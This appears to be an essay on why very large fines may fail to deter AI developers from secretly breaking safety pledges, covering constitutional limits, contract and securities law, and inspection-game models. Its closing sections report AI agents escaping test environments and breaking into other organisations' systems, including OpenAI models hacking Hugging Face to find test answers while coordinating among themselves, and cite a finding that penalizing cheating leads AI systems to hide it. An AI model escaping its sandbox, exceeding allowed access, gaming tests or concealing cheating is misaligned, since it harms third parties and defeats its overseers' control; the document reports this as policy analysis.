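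Some safety pledges also fall outside the Act. The Commission enforces the Act's legal duties, so breaking a promise that goes beyond them carries no fine. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how far this exemption covers models that a developer uses only internally.

### When a fine becomes unconstitutional

An American legislature could copy the EU's percentage or set a fine of $25 billion outright. The developer would invoke the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids excessive fines. The Supreme Court gave its main test in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), which concerned a man who tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was lawfully his, and his only crime was failing to report it. The Court ruled five to four that the government could not keep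 all of it, because the loss would be grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence.

A developer that skipped a test without hurting anyone would compare itself to that traveller. The government could answer that an untested model might endanger thousands of people, while an undeclared suitcase of lawful cash endangers nobody. It could add that the Court told judges to respect a legislature's view of how serious an offence is.

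Lower courts have upheld fines far larger than the damage. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $1.18 million against a Florida medical practice that had submitted 214 false claims to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The penalty was more than 1,500 times the government's loss of $755.54. A $25 billion penalty for a $500 million gain would be only 50 times the gain. But the Florida practice owed that much because Congress had set a minimum penalty for each false claim, and no judge has approved a comparable multiple for a sum in the billions.

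In 2019 the Colorado Supreme Court considered whether daily fines can add up to an excessive total. The state had fined a small hotel company $841,200, the sum of daily fines of $250 to $500, for going years without insurance for injured workers. The court held that the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies, a question the US Supreme Court has never decided. It ruled that judges should ask whether each day's fine suits the harm, or the risk of harm, from that day's offence. This helps enforcers, because $1 million a day for withholding tests on a dangerous model is much easier to defend than a single fine of $1.8 billion. The court also allowed companies to argue that they could not pay, which would help a start-up more than it would help Anthropic.

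### Whether courts accept rare detection as a reason

The Eighth Amendment limits fines that go to the government. The Supreme Court limits punitive damages, which a private plaintiff collects on top of compensation, under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer discovered his new car had been repainted before sale. A jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the Alabama courts cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court found even that amount grossly excessive. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the fines legislatures had set for similar conduct.

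That last comparison is a problem for anyone who wants heavy damages against AI developers. In *Gore*, the low $2,000 fine in Alabama's consumer law counted against the award. A developer could likewise cite the $1 million limit in SB 53 as evidence of what California considers a fair punishment for breaking a safety pledge.

Hylton notes that economists have long proposed raising damages as well as fines to offset rare detection. The Supreme Court accepted part of this idea in *Gore*, where it said that a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. It repeated the point in a 2008 case about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

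*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) shows that courts may give little weight to the argument that rare detection justifies larger penalties. A jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages against an insurance company that had treated customers in bad faith, on top of compensation that came to $1 million. The Utah Supreme Court defended the award partly by reasoning that such secretive conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. At those odds, Becker's multiplier would set the penalty for a $1 million harm at $50 billion. The US Supreme Court replied that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm to these customers, and that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The Utah court later reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million.

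Judges have still used the multiplier when the sums were small. Later in 2003, a federal appeals court in Chicago heard a case against a motel that had knowingly rented rooms infested with bedbugs. Two guests had each won $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37 to one. Judge Richard Posner upheld the award, reasoning that a wrongdoer who is caught half the time should pay twice as much when caught.

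A ratio of nine to one makes the total payment ten times the harm. If the gain from a breach equals the harm, this payment removes the profit when the detection probability is at least 10%, but a 2% probability requires a payment of 50 times the harm. The limit would also sharply reduce the awards that Gabriel Weil proposes for uninsurable risks. In the earlier example, $50 million of damage would allow $450 million in punitive damages instead of $10 billion. A plaintiff could argue that judges should count the harm that might have happened, which the Supreme Court allows. In 2007, however, the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and most victims of a possible catastrophe would be outside it.

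A legislature is therefore better placed than a jury to account for rare detection. It can find in advance that breaches are hard to discover and set a higher fine to reflect this. Judges would then start from that figure.

European courts also consider whether penalties are proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits penalties that are disproportionate to the offence, and the AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the Act. In competition cases, it has let the Commission raise the general level of fines when companies keep breaking the law because it is profitable. The Commission's guidelines for those cases allow it to increase a fine above the unlawful gain. This reasoning supports fines larger than the gain, but it does not require the Commission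 to divide the gain by the chance of detection. Fines also cannot exceed the limit in the legislation, even if a larger fine would be a better deterrent.

### Why rivals cannot write the penalty into a contract

Developers might try to avoid these limits by promising each other to run certain tests and agreeing that anyone who broke the promise would pay $25 billion. Such a contract would resemble the bargain Cullen O'Keefe imagined between companies X and Y. American and English courts would probably refuse to enforce the penalty, for related reasons.

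American courts enforce an agreed payment for breach, known as liquidated damages, if it is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. The usual statement of the rule is section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under that section, the sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and will not enforce it.

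Suppose Y skips its tests and releases its model early, gaining $500 million and causing X to lose $200 million in sales. A clause that required Y to pay about $200 million would probably be valid, but Y would still profit from breaking the promise even if X were certain to find out. The parties could argue that X's loss is hard to measure, which would justify a generous estimate but not multiplying it by 50 to make up for how seldom X discovers a breach. The danger to the public would not do much to justify a larger sum either, since courts usually compare the penalty with X's own loss.

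Under the same section, if a private performance bond requires a payment as a penalty, a court will enforce it only up to the loss that the breach caused. X and Y therefore cannot solve the problem by each depositing $25 billion with a bank. A legislature could require such deposits and order them forfeited after a breach, but a developer could still argue that the forfeiture was an excessive fine.

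English law has been more flexible since the UK Supreme Court decided *Cavendish v. Makdessi* in 2015. A businessman sold most of his stake in an advertising group, promised not to compete with it, and broke the promise. The contract then let the buyer keep large payments it still owed him. The court upheld those terms, regardless of how much loss the buyer could prove, because the buyer had a legitimate interest in protecting what it had bought. Courts now refuse to enforce such a clause only if its burden is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. In a companion case, the court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, though the operator could show no direct loss.

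Under the English test, X could argue that it has a legitimate interest in Y's tests because a disaster at one developer would hurt them all, and that no smaller sum would protect that interest when detection is so rare. This argument is reasonable but untested. *Makdessi* concerned a negotiated sale and a small parking charge, and a court could easily find a payment of 50 times the breaker's gain out of all proportion to that interest.

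Signing even an enforceable clause could be legally risky, because competition law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as evidence of an unlawful agreement. Speeches supporting the same policy are weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed contract with a $25 billion penalty for releasing a model too soon would be the proof these plaintiffs lack. Plaintiffs who win such cases collect three times their losses.

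A court may strike down the contract even if the companies' motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that a defendant cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is harmful. An agreement to run the same tests that leaves each company free to choose its release dates and prices would be easier to defend than an agreement to wait for one another. A heavier penalty for going ahead would make the contract look more like an agreement to wait.

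Congress could remove much of this risk by passing an antitrust exemption. Roll Call reports that a 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and that the June draft would extend it through 2035. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. A waiver would make it safer for developers to agree on tests, but a court could still refuse to enforce the penalty unless the waiver also changed contract law.

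### False safety statements to investors

A developer that lies to investors about its safety work can owe far more than the maximum penalties under the AI laws. Securities law sets no fixed cap on investors' damages, and investors can sue without waiting for an attorney general. Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the Justice Department could also prosecute AI misconduct under existing fraud and securities laws.

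The rules are strictest for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. If its registration statement contains a materially false claim, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can claim up to the offering price minus what the shares are worth when they sue, or minus the sale price if they sold earlier. Anthropic raised at least $81.3 billion in November 2026 at $83 a share. Suppose it had falsely claimed in its registration statement that it ran a certain test on every model, and the price fell to about $57 when the truth came out. If the original buyers still held all the shares, they would have lost about $25 billion, which is the sanction needed in the example.

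That figure is an upper estimate for such a fall. Anthropic could reduce it by showing that part of the fall had other causes. Investors care about safety tests mainly because skipping them could lead to fines, lost customers or an accident. If the only legal consequence were a $1 million penalty, news of a skipped test might hardly affect the share price. Some shareholders might approve of a breach that brought a profitable model to market sooner.

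For later statements, and for private companies such as OpenAI that sell shares to selected investors, investors rely mainly on the general ban on securities fraud. They must show that the company deceived them knowingly or with extreme recklessness, and that the deception caused their loss. A 2% fall in the value of a $1.4 trillion company is $28 billion, but only people who bought at the inflated price and lost money when the truth emerged can claim compensation. Much of the compensation also comes from the company's other shareholders.

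In criminal cases, a federal court can instead fine a convicted company up to twice its gain from the crime or twice the loss to others, whichever is larger. If prosecutors could attribute the $500 million gain to fraud, a $1 billion fine would deter the breach at a 50% chance of detection. Taking the gain away as well would lower the required chance to 33%. A $12.5 billion loss to investors would permit a $25 billion fine, but prosecutors would have to prove the loss to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

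Time limits seriously weaken penalties for breaches that stay hidden. Investors must bring claims over a false registration statement within three years of the offering, and fraud claims within five years of the deception, even if they could not have discovered it sooner. A developer that hid its deception for five years would be safe from both kinds of private suit.

Companies can also avoid liability by saying less. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

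State AI laws make it harder for developers to stay silent. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the other steps it took under its framework with each new model. If the developer invents a test result, California can fine it at most $1 million for the false summary, but investors who relied on the summary can sue for all the losses it caused them.

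## Why regulators and courts hold back from extreme penalties

A legislature can write a $25 billion penalty into law, but developers will discount it if they doubt that anyone would impose it. Courts may want more proof before taking so much money from one company, and regulators and prosecutors may prefer not to seek a penalty that large.

### How a larger fine raises the standard of proof

In Becker's basic model, a government sets the detection probability p and the sanction F separately. In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) argued that the two are linked when courts convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. A wrongful conviction does more damage when the penalty is larger, so judges and juries want to be surer of guilt. The probability of conviction therefore falls as the penalty rises. Andreoni concluded that maximum penalties for every offence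 may encourage crime.

Suppose a judge's reluctance to punish an innocent developer grows in proportion to the fine, while the reluctance to let a guilty one go stays the same. Doubling the fine then doubles the odds of guilt the judge requires. A judge who required guilt to be four times as likely as innocence (80% certainty) before imposing a $25 billion fine would require it to be eight times as likely (about 89%) before imposing $50 billion.

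The effect on deterrence depends on how many cases fall between those two standards. Suppose investigators discover 4% of breaches like that of the developer that could gain $500 million by secretly skipping promised tests. If half of the discovered cases meet the 80% standard, p is 2% and the expected penalty is $500 million, just enough to deter. If doubling the fine raises the standard to 89% and only one case in five meets it, p falls to 0.8% and the expected penalty falls to $400 million, so the breach is profitable again. Doubling a fine always lowers the expected penalty if it cuts convictions by more than half.

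A stricter standard also protects developers that kept their pledges, which restores some of the lost deterrence. Suppose the false-sanction probability q falls from 0.5% to 0.05% when the fine doubles. The deterrent amount, (p − q)F, is $375 million under either fine, but a compliant developer's expected loss falls from $125 million to $25 million.

Andreoni proposes making fines rise with the severity of the offence, so that courts face the most drastic penalties only in the gravest cases. His argument fits criminal trials best. The penalties in state AI laws are civil, and a civil court normally only needs to find that a breach is more likely than not. Those laws also set a maximum rather than a fixed sum, so a doubtful judge can impose a small fine instead of none. The chance of punishment then falls less as the maximum rises, but the developer will base its decision on the fine it expects,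 which may be far below the maximum.

### Judges in a laboratory

Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, tested whether people hesitate in this way. They recruited 144 participants in Bonn, most of them students, and paired each potential thief with a judge. Every participant had 2,400 points, worth €4.80, and the researchers set aside another 2,400 points per pair for a children's charity. The potential thief could take the charity's money. In some decisions, the money also had a 50% chance of disappearing by accident if nobody took it. The judge saw only that the money was gone and could then impose a fine of 1,200 points in some decisions and 3,600 in others. Imposing the fine did not change the judge's own earnings.

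Judges held back from the large fine only when they might be wrong about the theft. When the money could vanish by accident, 58% of judges imposed the small fine and 31% imposed the large one. When it could not, so that judges could be certain of the theft, 86% imposed the small fine and 83% imposed the large one.

Tripling the fine still reduced theft. In half of the sessions, potential thieves chose whether to take the money, and when accidents were possible, the larger fine cut the share who took it from 78% to 44%. In the other sessions, they stated what they would do for every possible number of judges willing to punish. Feess and colleagues used those answers to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the judges' reluctance. If judges had been as willing to impose the large fine as the small one, theft would have fallen from 34% to 12%. At the judges' actual rates, it fell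 only to 27%, so their reluctance removed about two-thirds of the extra deterrence.

Some of the remaining deterrence probably depended on potential thieves overestimating how often judges would impose the large fine. They expected five judges in twelve to impose it, but fewer than four did. A fined thief also lost the 2,400 stolen points, so at the judges' actual rates, the average loss from stealing fell from 2,100 points to about 1,850 when the fine tripled. Thieves who learned this from experience might have stolen more.

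Feess and colleagues mention, however, a similar experiment by Baumann and Friehe that found no difference in the chance of punishment between groups with different sanctions. Students deciding whether to fine someone €7 may also be a poor guide to how a court would decide whether to take $25 billion. Still, the contrast between certain and uncertain guilt is useful to anyone drafting a safety pledge. If a developer must keep a dated record of each promised test, a court can be fairly sure whether the developer ran the tests, and has less reason to avoid a heavy fine.

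### Fines that lead inspectors to relax

A large fine can also lead a regulator to look for breaches less often. Becker wanted governments to inspect rarely to save money. In the inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement, inspectors themselves choose to inspect less when fines rise, which cancels the benefit of the larger fine. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, used this game to challenge the economic theory of punishment.

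In the game, a developer gains g if it breaks its pledge and loses F if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses c on each inspection and gains b from catching a breach. Inspecting a guilty developer always reveals the breach, F is larger than g, and b is larger than c.

If inspectors always check, developers keep their pledges and the inspections waste money. If inspectors therefore stop, developers start breaking their pledges, which makes inspections worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, both act unpredictably.

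Let y be the probability of an inspection and x the probability of a breach. A developer has no preference between keeping and breaking its pledge when g − yF = 0, and an inspector has no preference between checking and staying away when xb − c = 0. This gives

y = g/F and x = c/b

When a developer gains $500 million by breaking a pledge and faces a $25 billion sanction if caught, inspectors check 2% of the time. If an inspection costs $5 million and the regulator values catching a breach at $50 million, developers break their pledges 10% of the time. Doubling the sanction to $50 billion deters breaches at first, but inspectors then find too few to cover their costs and check less often. Inspections fall to 1%, where the expected penalty is again $500 million and developers again break their pledges 10% of the time.

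Cheaper inspections would work where the larger fine did not. If an inspection cost $2.5 million, the breach rate would fall to 5%. A regulator could lower the cost by requiring developers to keep test records in a standard form, so that an inspection took days instead of the 11 weeks that METR spent at Anthropic.

The result depends on b staying the same when the fine rises. If an agency keeps part of the money it collects, or its lawyers build careers on large cases, a larger fine also makes a catch more valuable to them. If b doubled with the fine in the example, the breach rate would halve. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) used empirical studies to rebuild the game with more detailed payoffs and found that severity may affect offending. The paradox also arises only when the fine exceeds the gain, so it does not arise under the low caps in the state AI laws.

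### Committing to inspections in advance

A regulator can escape the paradox if it commits to an inspection schedule before the developer decides what to do. Suppose it must inspect 2.1% of the time, whatever it expects to find. With a $25 billion sanction, the developer would expect to lose $525 million by breaking its pledge, more than it would gain, so it complies. If the sanction doubles, inspecting 1.05% of the time is enough, so the regulator can again use larger fines to make up for fewer inspections, as Becker proposed.

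In inspector leadership, an inspector commits to an inspection strategy and announces it in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that this approach applies naturally to inspection problems. In *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), an inspector with a limited number of inspections commits to a random schedule, and the other side then acts legally as long as any inspections remain. A regulator with a small budget should therefore never let a developer learn that the year's last inspection is over.

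When an inspection schedule deters breaches, inspectors find nothing. After several years without findings, officials will want to spend the money elsewhere, and a developer that expects this will not believe that inspections will continue as scheduled. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. To save money, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let manufacturers certify more and more of their own planes, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed them largely on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

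Wagner and Knoepfle find that a regulator that cannot commit to inspections in advance may still secure full compliance by building a reputation for vigilance. In their model, the regulator does best by inspecting at predictable intervals, because a company notices at once if an inspection is missed. Random inspections would cost less, but a company cannot tell whether a lazy regulator has skipped one. Predictable inspections work only if a violation lasts long enough for the next inspector to find it. A missing test record would usually still be missing a year later, but a developer could stop its staff from using a forbidden model the day before a visit.

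Wagner and Knoepfle suggest getting the savings from random inspections by having one body plan them and another carry them out, with public records that anyone can check. A legislature can also require inspections instead of leaving the decision to officials, as Illinois has done with its audit requirement. The Illinois Attorney General can still decide whether to act on what an auditor finds.

Commitment also has drawbacks. *Commitment versus Flexibility* argues that a strict, uniform policy of investigating pollution deters polluters but leads to too much enforcement, because the agency must pursue minor incidents as well as serious ones. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, found that the game can still produce surprising results when the inspector moves first, including more crime when police are rewarded.

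In experiments, people only partly behave as the inspection game predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people in Leipzig play 30 rounds in groups of four. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and each had an inspector. A theft earned 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Inspectors paid 5 points to check and received 10 for catching a thief. According to the theory, people should have stolen half the time under either punishment, while inspectors should have checked 83% of the time under the light one and 20% under the heavy one.

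The heavier punishment reduced both theft and inspections, but it reduced theft more, and inspections fell by less than the theory predicted. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people do not reason as far ahead as the theory assumes. A developer's lawyers may reason further ahead than these participants did, but a government inspector with an annual quota has less freedom to cut back on inspections. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines deterred violations in an inspection game, though standard theory predicts that result for the version they tested.

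*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy others who are doing better. Very large penalties tended to eliminate crime, but so did penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. Inspectors of AI developers are scarce too, but the model may not fit these developers well, because a handful of companies with their own lawyers are unlikely to choose their conduct by copying whichever rival did well last time.

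### Making one developer pay for the others

A developer fined $25 billion for a $500 million gain is paying for its own breach and for 49 others that nobody caught. If two developers skip the same test for the same reason and only one is caught, that one pays $25 billion and the other pays nothing. Many people would call that unfair, even if both deserved some punishment.

The usual defence is that both developers faced the same odds and knew the penalty, and either could have avoided it by running the test. This is a good answer when the promise is clear, but a weaker one when the promise is vague or the odds differ. Investigators are more likely to catch a developer that keeps thorough records than one that writes nothing down, so the company punished may be far from the worst offender. Officials who can bring only one case in fifty are also largely free to choose their target, and could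 choose a developer that the government dislikes for other reasons.

Polinsky and Shavell have added fairness to the economic model. If people object to penalties that seem out of proportion to the offence, the model counts their objection as a loss to society, and the largest possible fine is generally no longer the best one. With a smaller fine, the regulator has to catch more breaches. In the example, a $5 billion fine means catching 10% of them.

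Elected officials may avoid extreme penalties because they look cruel. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2021 that governments could enforce almost any regulation by seizing the homes of a few people who broke it, but that voters would despise a government that did this, even if the policy saved lives. He makes an exception for crimes such as murder, for which harsh punishment is popular. A rich technology company would attract less sympathy than a homeowner, so voters' dislike of harsh penalties probably protects AI developers less than most offenders. After an accident, the public might want a penalty larger than the breach deserved.

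### Companies that prosecutors do not want to destroy

American prosecutors became warier of charging large companies after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged it with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about Enron, a client that had gone bankrupt. Many clients left, and after a jury convicted the firm in June, it gave up auditing public companies. The fine was only $500,000, but the firm had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had almost no business left.

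Prosecutors have since relied heavily on deferred prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, the government files charges but promises to drop them if the company pays a penalty, cooperates and reforms itself over a set period, often three years. The company avoids a conviction, which might cause it to lose licences or government contracts. In 2013 Eric Holder, then the US Attorney General, told senators that some banks had become so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because criminal charges might harm the economy.

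Boeing's case is the closest parallel to a hidden breach of a safety pledge. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, equal to Boeing's estimated savings from avoiding extra simulator training for pilots. A penalty equal to the gain deters only if detection is certain. Counting the compensation, Boeing paid about ten times what it had saved, but most of that was owed because the planes had crashed, and a developer that skipped a test without causing an accident would have nobody to compensate.

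In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the terms of the plea. The Justice Department then settled again in 2025 without requiring a conviction, and the judge dismissed the case that November.

A developer that studies such cases will expect a settlement. If it thinks prosecutors would accept a fifth of a $25 billion penalty, its expected penalty at a 2% chance of detection is $100 million, not $500 million. Raising the legal penalty to $125 billion would restore deterrence only if settlements rose in proportion. Prosecutors would probably be even less willing to ask for the full amount.

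Prosecutors may have drawn too strong a lesson from Andersen. An auditor depends on its reputation, so Andersen was unusually easy to destroy, and clients had started leaving before the trial. In 2013 the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking American sanctions, paid almost $9 billion and stayed in business. Anthropic could pay a $25 billion fine, so a prosecutor would have little reason to hold back for fear of ruining the company. The concern is more serious for a smaller developer, or for a penalty that shuts down models that hospitals and government departments rely on.

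### The first cases under AI laws

AI safety laws are too new to have produced a record of large penalties. Congress has not passed an AI safety law, but Merken and Scarcella report that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that conceals known weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

The FTC's willingness to act can change with the administration. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, citing the government's AI policy. A developer deciding today whether to break a pledge therefore has to guess who will be in charge when the breach is discovered.

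In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals and had advertised a very low error rate. The Attorney General alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and promised clearer disclosures, but paid no fine.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and there is no public record of a penalty under it. An early dispute shows how hard a violation could be to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act independently over long periods. A court would have had to interpret the framework before deciding whether OpenAI had violated it.

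The European Commission went further in October 2026, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of how the EU would enforce its rules. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission wanted to know whether any victims were based in the EU.

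*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". A formal investigation would still be an early step toward a fine.

These cases are little evidence of how often the Commission would catch a developer that kept quiet, because both companies announced the incidents themselves. Merken and Scarcella add that outside researchers have since identified further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI-linked agents. Outsiders could find those because they involved other organisations' systems, but a skipped test leaves no affected system to examine.

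The Commission also has to overcome the AI Act's exemption for research, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute that the Act covers this. If the Commission drops or loses this argument, developers will have good reason to think that the 3% fine does not apply to much of what they promise to do before releasing a model.

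## How heavy penalties change what developers hide, test and promise

A 2% chance of a $25 billion penalty offsets the $500 million that a developer gains by secretly skipping promised tests. This calculation assumes that the chance of detection and the pledge stay fixed, but a developer facing the penalty can change both. Instead of keeping its pledges, it can spend money to make a breach harder to discover, stop running checks that might reveal one, or promise less.

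### Spending money to avoid detection

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, studied offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of being caught and fined. He found that the best fine in that case is not necessarily the largest possible one, because a larger fine makes offenders willing to spend more on avoiding detection. That spending produces nothing useful, so fines cost society more than Becker assumed when he treated them as almost free.

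Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, set out a version of this model in equations. Let x be the amount a developer spends on avoidance and p(x) the chance of detection that remains. A developer that breaks its pledge chooses x to make its total expected cost, p(x)F + x, as small as possible. It keeps spending until another dollar would reduce the expected penalty by less than a dollar. The penalty deters only if this smallest total is at least as large as the gain:

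min [p(x)F + x] ≥ g

Suppose a developer could cut its chance of detection from 2% to 1% by spending $100 million. Under a $5 billion fine, this would save only $50 million in expected penalties, so the spending would not be worthwhile. Under a $25 billion fine, it would save $250 million. The expected cost of the breach, including the $100 million, would then fall from $500 million to $350 million, leaving an average profit of $150 million on a breach worth $500 million. The fine would have to rise to $40 billion to remove that profit.

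A fine that large could make it worthwhile for the developer to spend more on avoiding detection. If another $200 million would cut the chance of detection to 0.25%, the breach would cost $400 million under the $40 billion fine, and it would take an $80 billion fine to deter it. If the developer could remove all risk of detection for less than $500 million, no fine would deter the breach.

Avoidance weakens the deterrent effect of a larger fine but does not by itself make a larger fine increase violations. For any given spending on avoidance, a developer caught breaching its pledge is worse off under a larger fine. Friehe and Miceli show that crime can rise with the fine only if the authorities also put less effort into enforcement. The authorities may do so if avoidance makes each hour of investigation less productive. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006), which also extends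 Malik's model, found that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests while offenders possibly commit more crimes. A regulator that raised its fines and then caught fewer developers could not tell from this whether they were complying more or hiding breaches better.

Spending to avoid detection can also affect how serious a breach a developer commits. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) show that offenders choose less serious offences when fines rise faster for worse ones, but that a general increase in fines leads them to spend more on avoiding detection. The lower chance of detection may then make a more serious offence profitable. For example, a developer that has already paid to hide one skipped test might be able to hide five for little more.

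Legislators often respond to concealment by punishing the cover-up as well. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that this partly repeats the problem, because it gives offenders a reason to hide the cover-up too. Discouraging every layer of concealment would require penalizing each layer more heavily than the one beneath it, and courts can hardly tell the layers apart. He would put more effort into designing investigations and rules of evidence so that money spent on concealment achieves less. For example, the prospect of bargaining with prosecutors gives employees a reason to keep their own copies of documents. A safety pledge could require a developer to file a dated record of each test with an outside body when it runs the test, so that the developer could not alter that copy later.

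Penalties can have a similar effect in AI training. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) used a mathematical model and found that penalizing detected cheating can lead a system to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

### Why a liable company may check less

Executives do not always know about a breach. For example, a team that is behind schedule may skip a promised test and tell nobody. A company can try to find, record and report such breaches itself, which is called self-policing. But Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that heavy penalties can discourage self-policing, because a company that looks for violations may create evidence against itself.

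*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring staff raises a company's expected fines. Without monitoring, five employees break the rules and the authorities detect each violation with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one full fine, F. With monitoring, only three break the rules, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, because investigators can demand the company's records or an employee may disclose what the monitoring found. The company then expects to pay 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. Because monitoring adds 0.5F to the expected penalty, a larger fine makes it less attractive. With a $25 billion fine, monitoring raises the expected penalty from $25 billion to $37.5 billion.

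Monitoring can also reduce the expected penalty. In a second example, it cuts the number of violations from five to two and raises the probability of detection only to one in three. The company then expects to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one, so it has some reason to monitor. But Becker's approach sets the fine at the harm from a violation divided by the probability of detection. With that fine, monitoring saves the company only as much as the harm from one violation, while the public avoids the harm from three, so the company will probably monitor too little.

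The argument is strongest for breaches that employees commit without permission. Executives who order a breach already know about it, and monitoring would only add to the evidence. A similar problem affects some promised evaluations, because their results can create new duties. For example, if Anthropic faced a severe penalty for publishing its promised risk analyses late, its managers would have a reason to delay any evaluation whose results might require one.

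Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might also discourage monitoring within it, though they identify conditions under which civil fines could improve deterrence.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Working as agents, the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they searched for the test answers. Hochberg reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board inside OpenAI and about 700 joined the attack.

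Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems, and a few days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). According to Hochberg, OpenAI realised the intruders were its own models only after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI's checks had partly worked. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it detected unexpected behaviour by the models and investigated. It also says that earlier, in May, agents had used an internal software system to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and that in early July they compromised the same system and caused an outage. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the tests so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. It says the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe.

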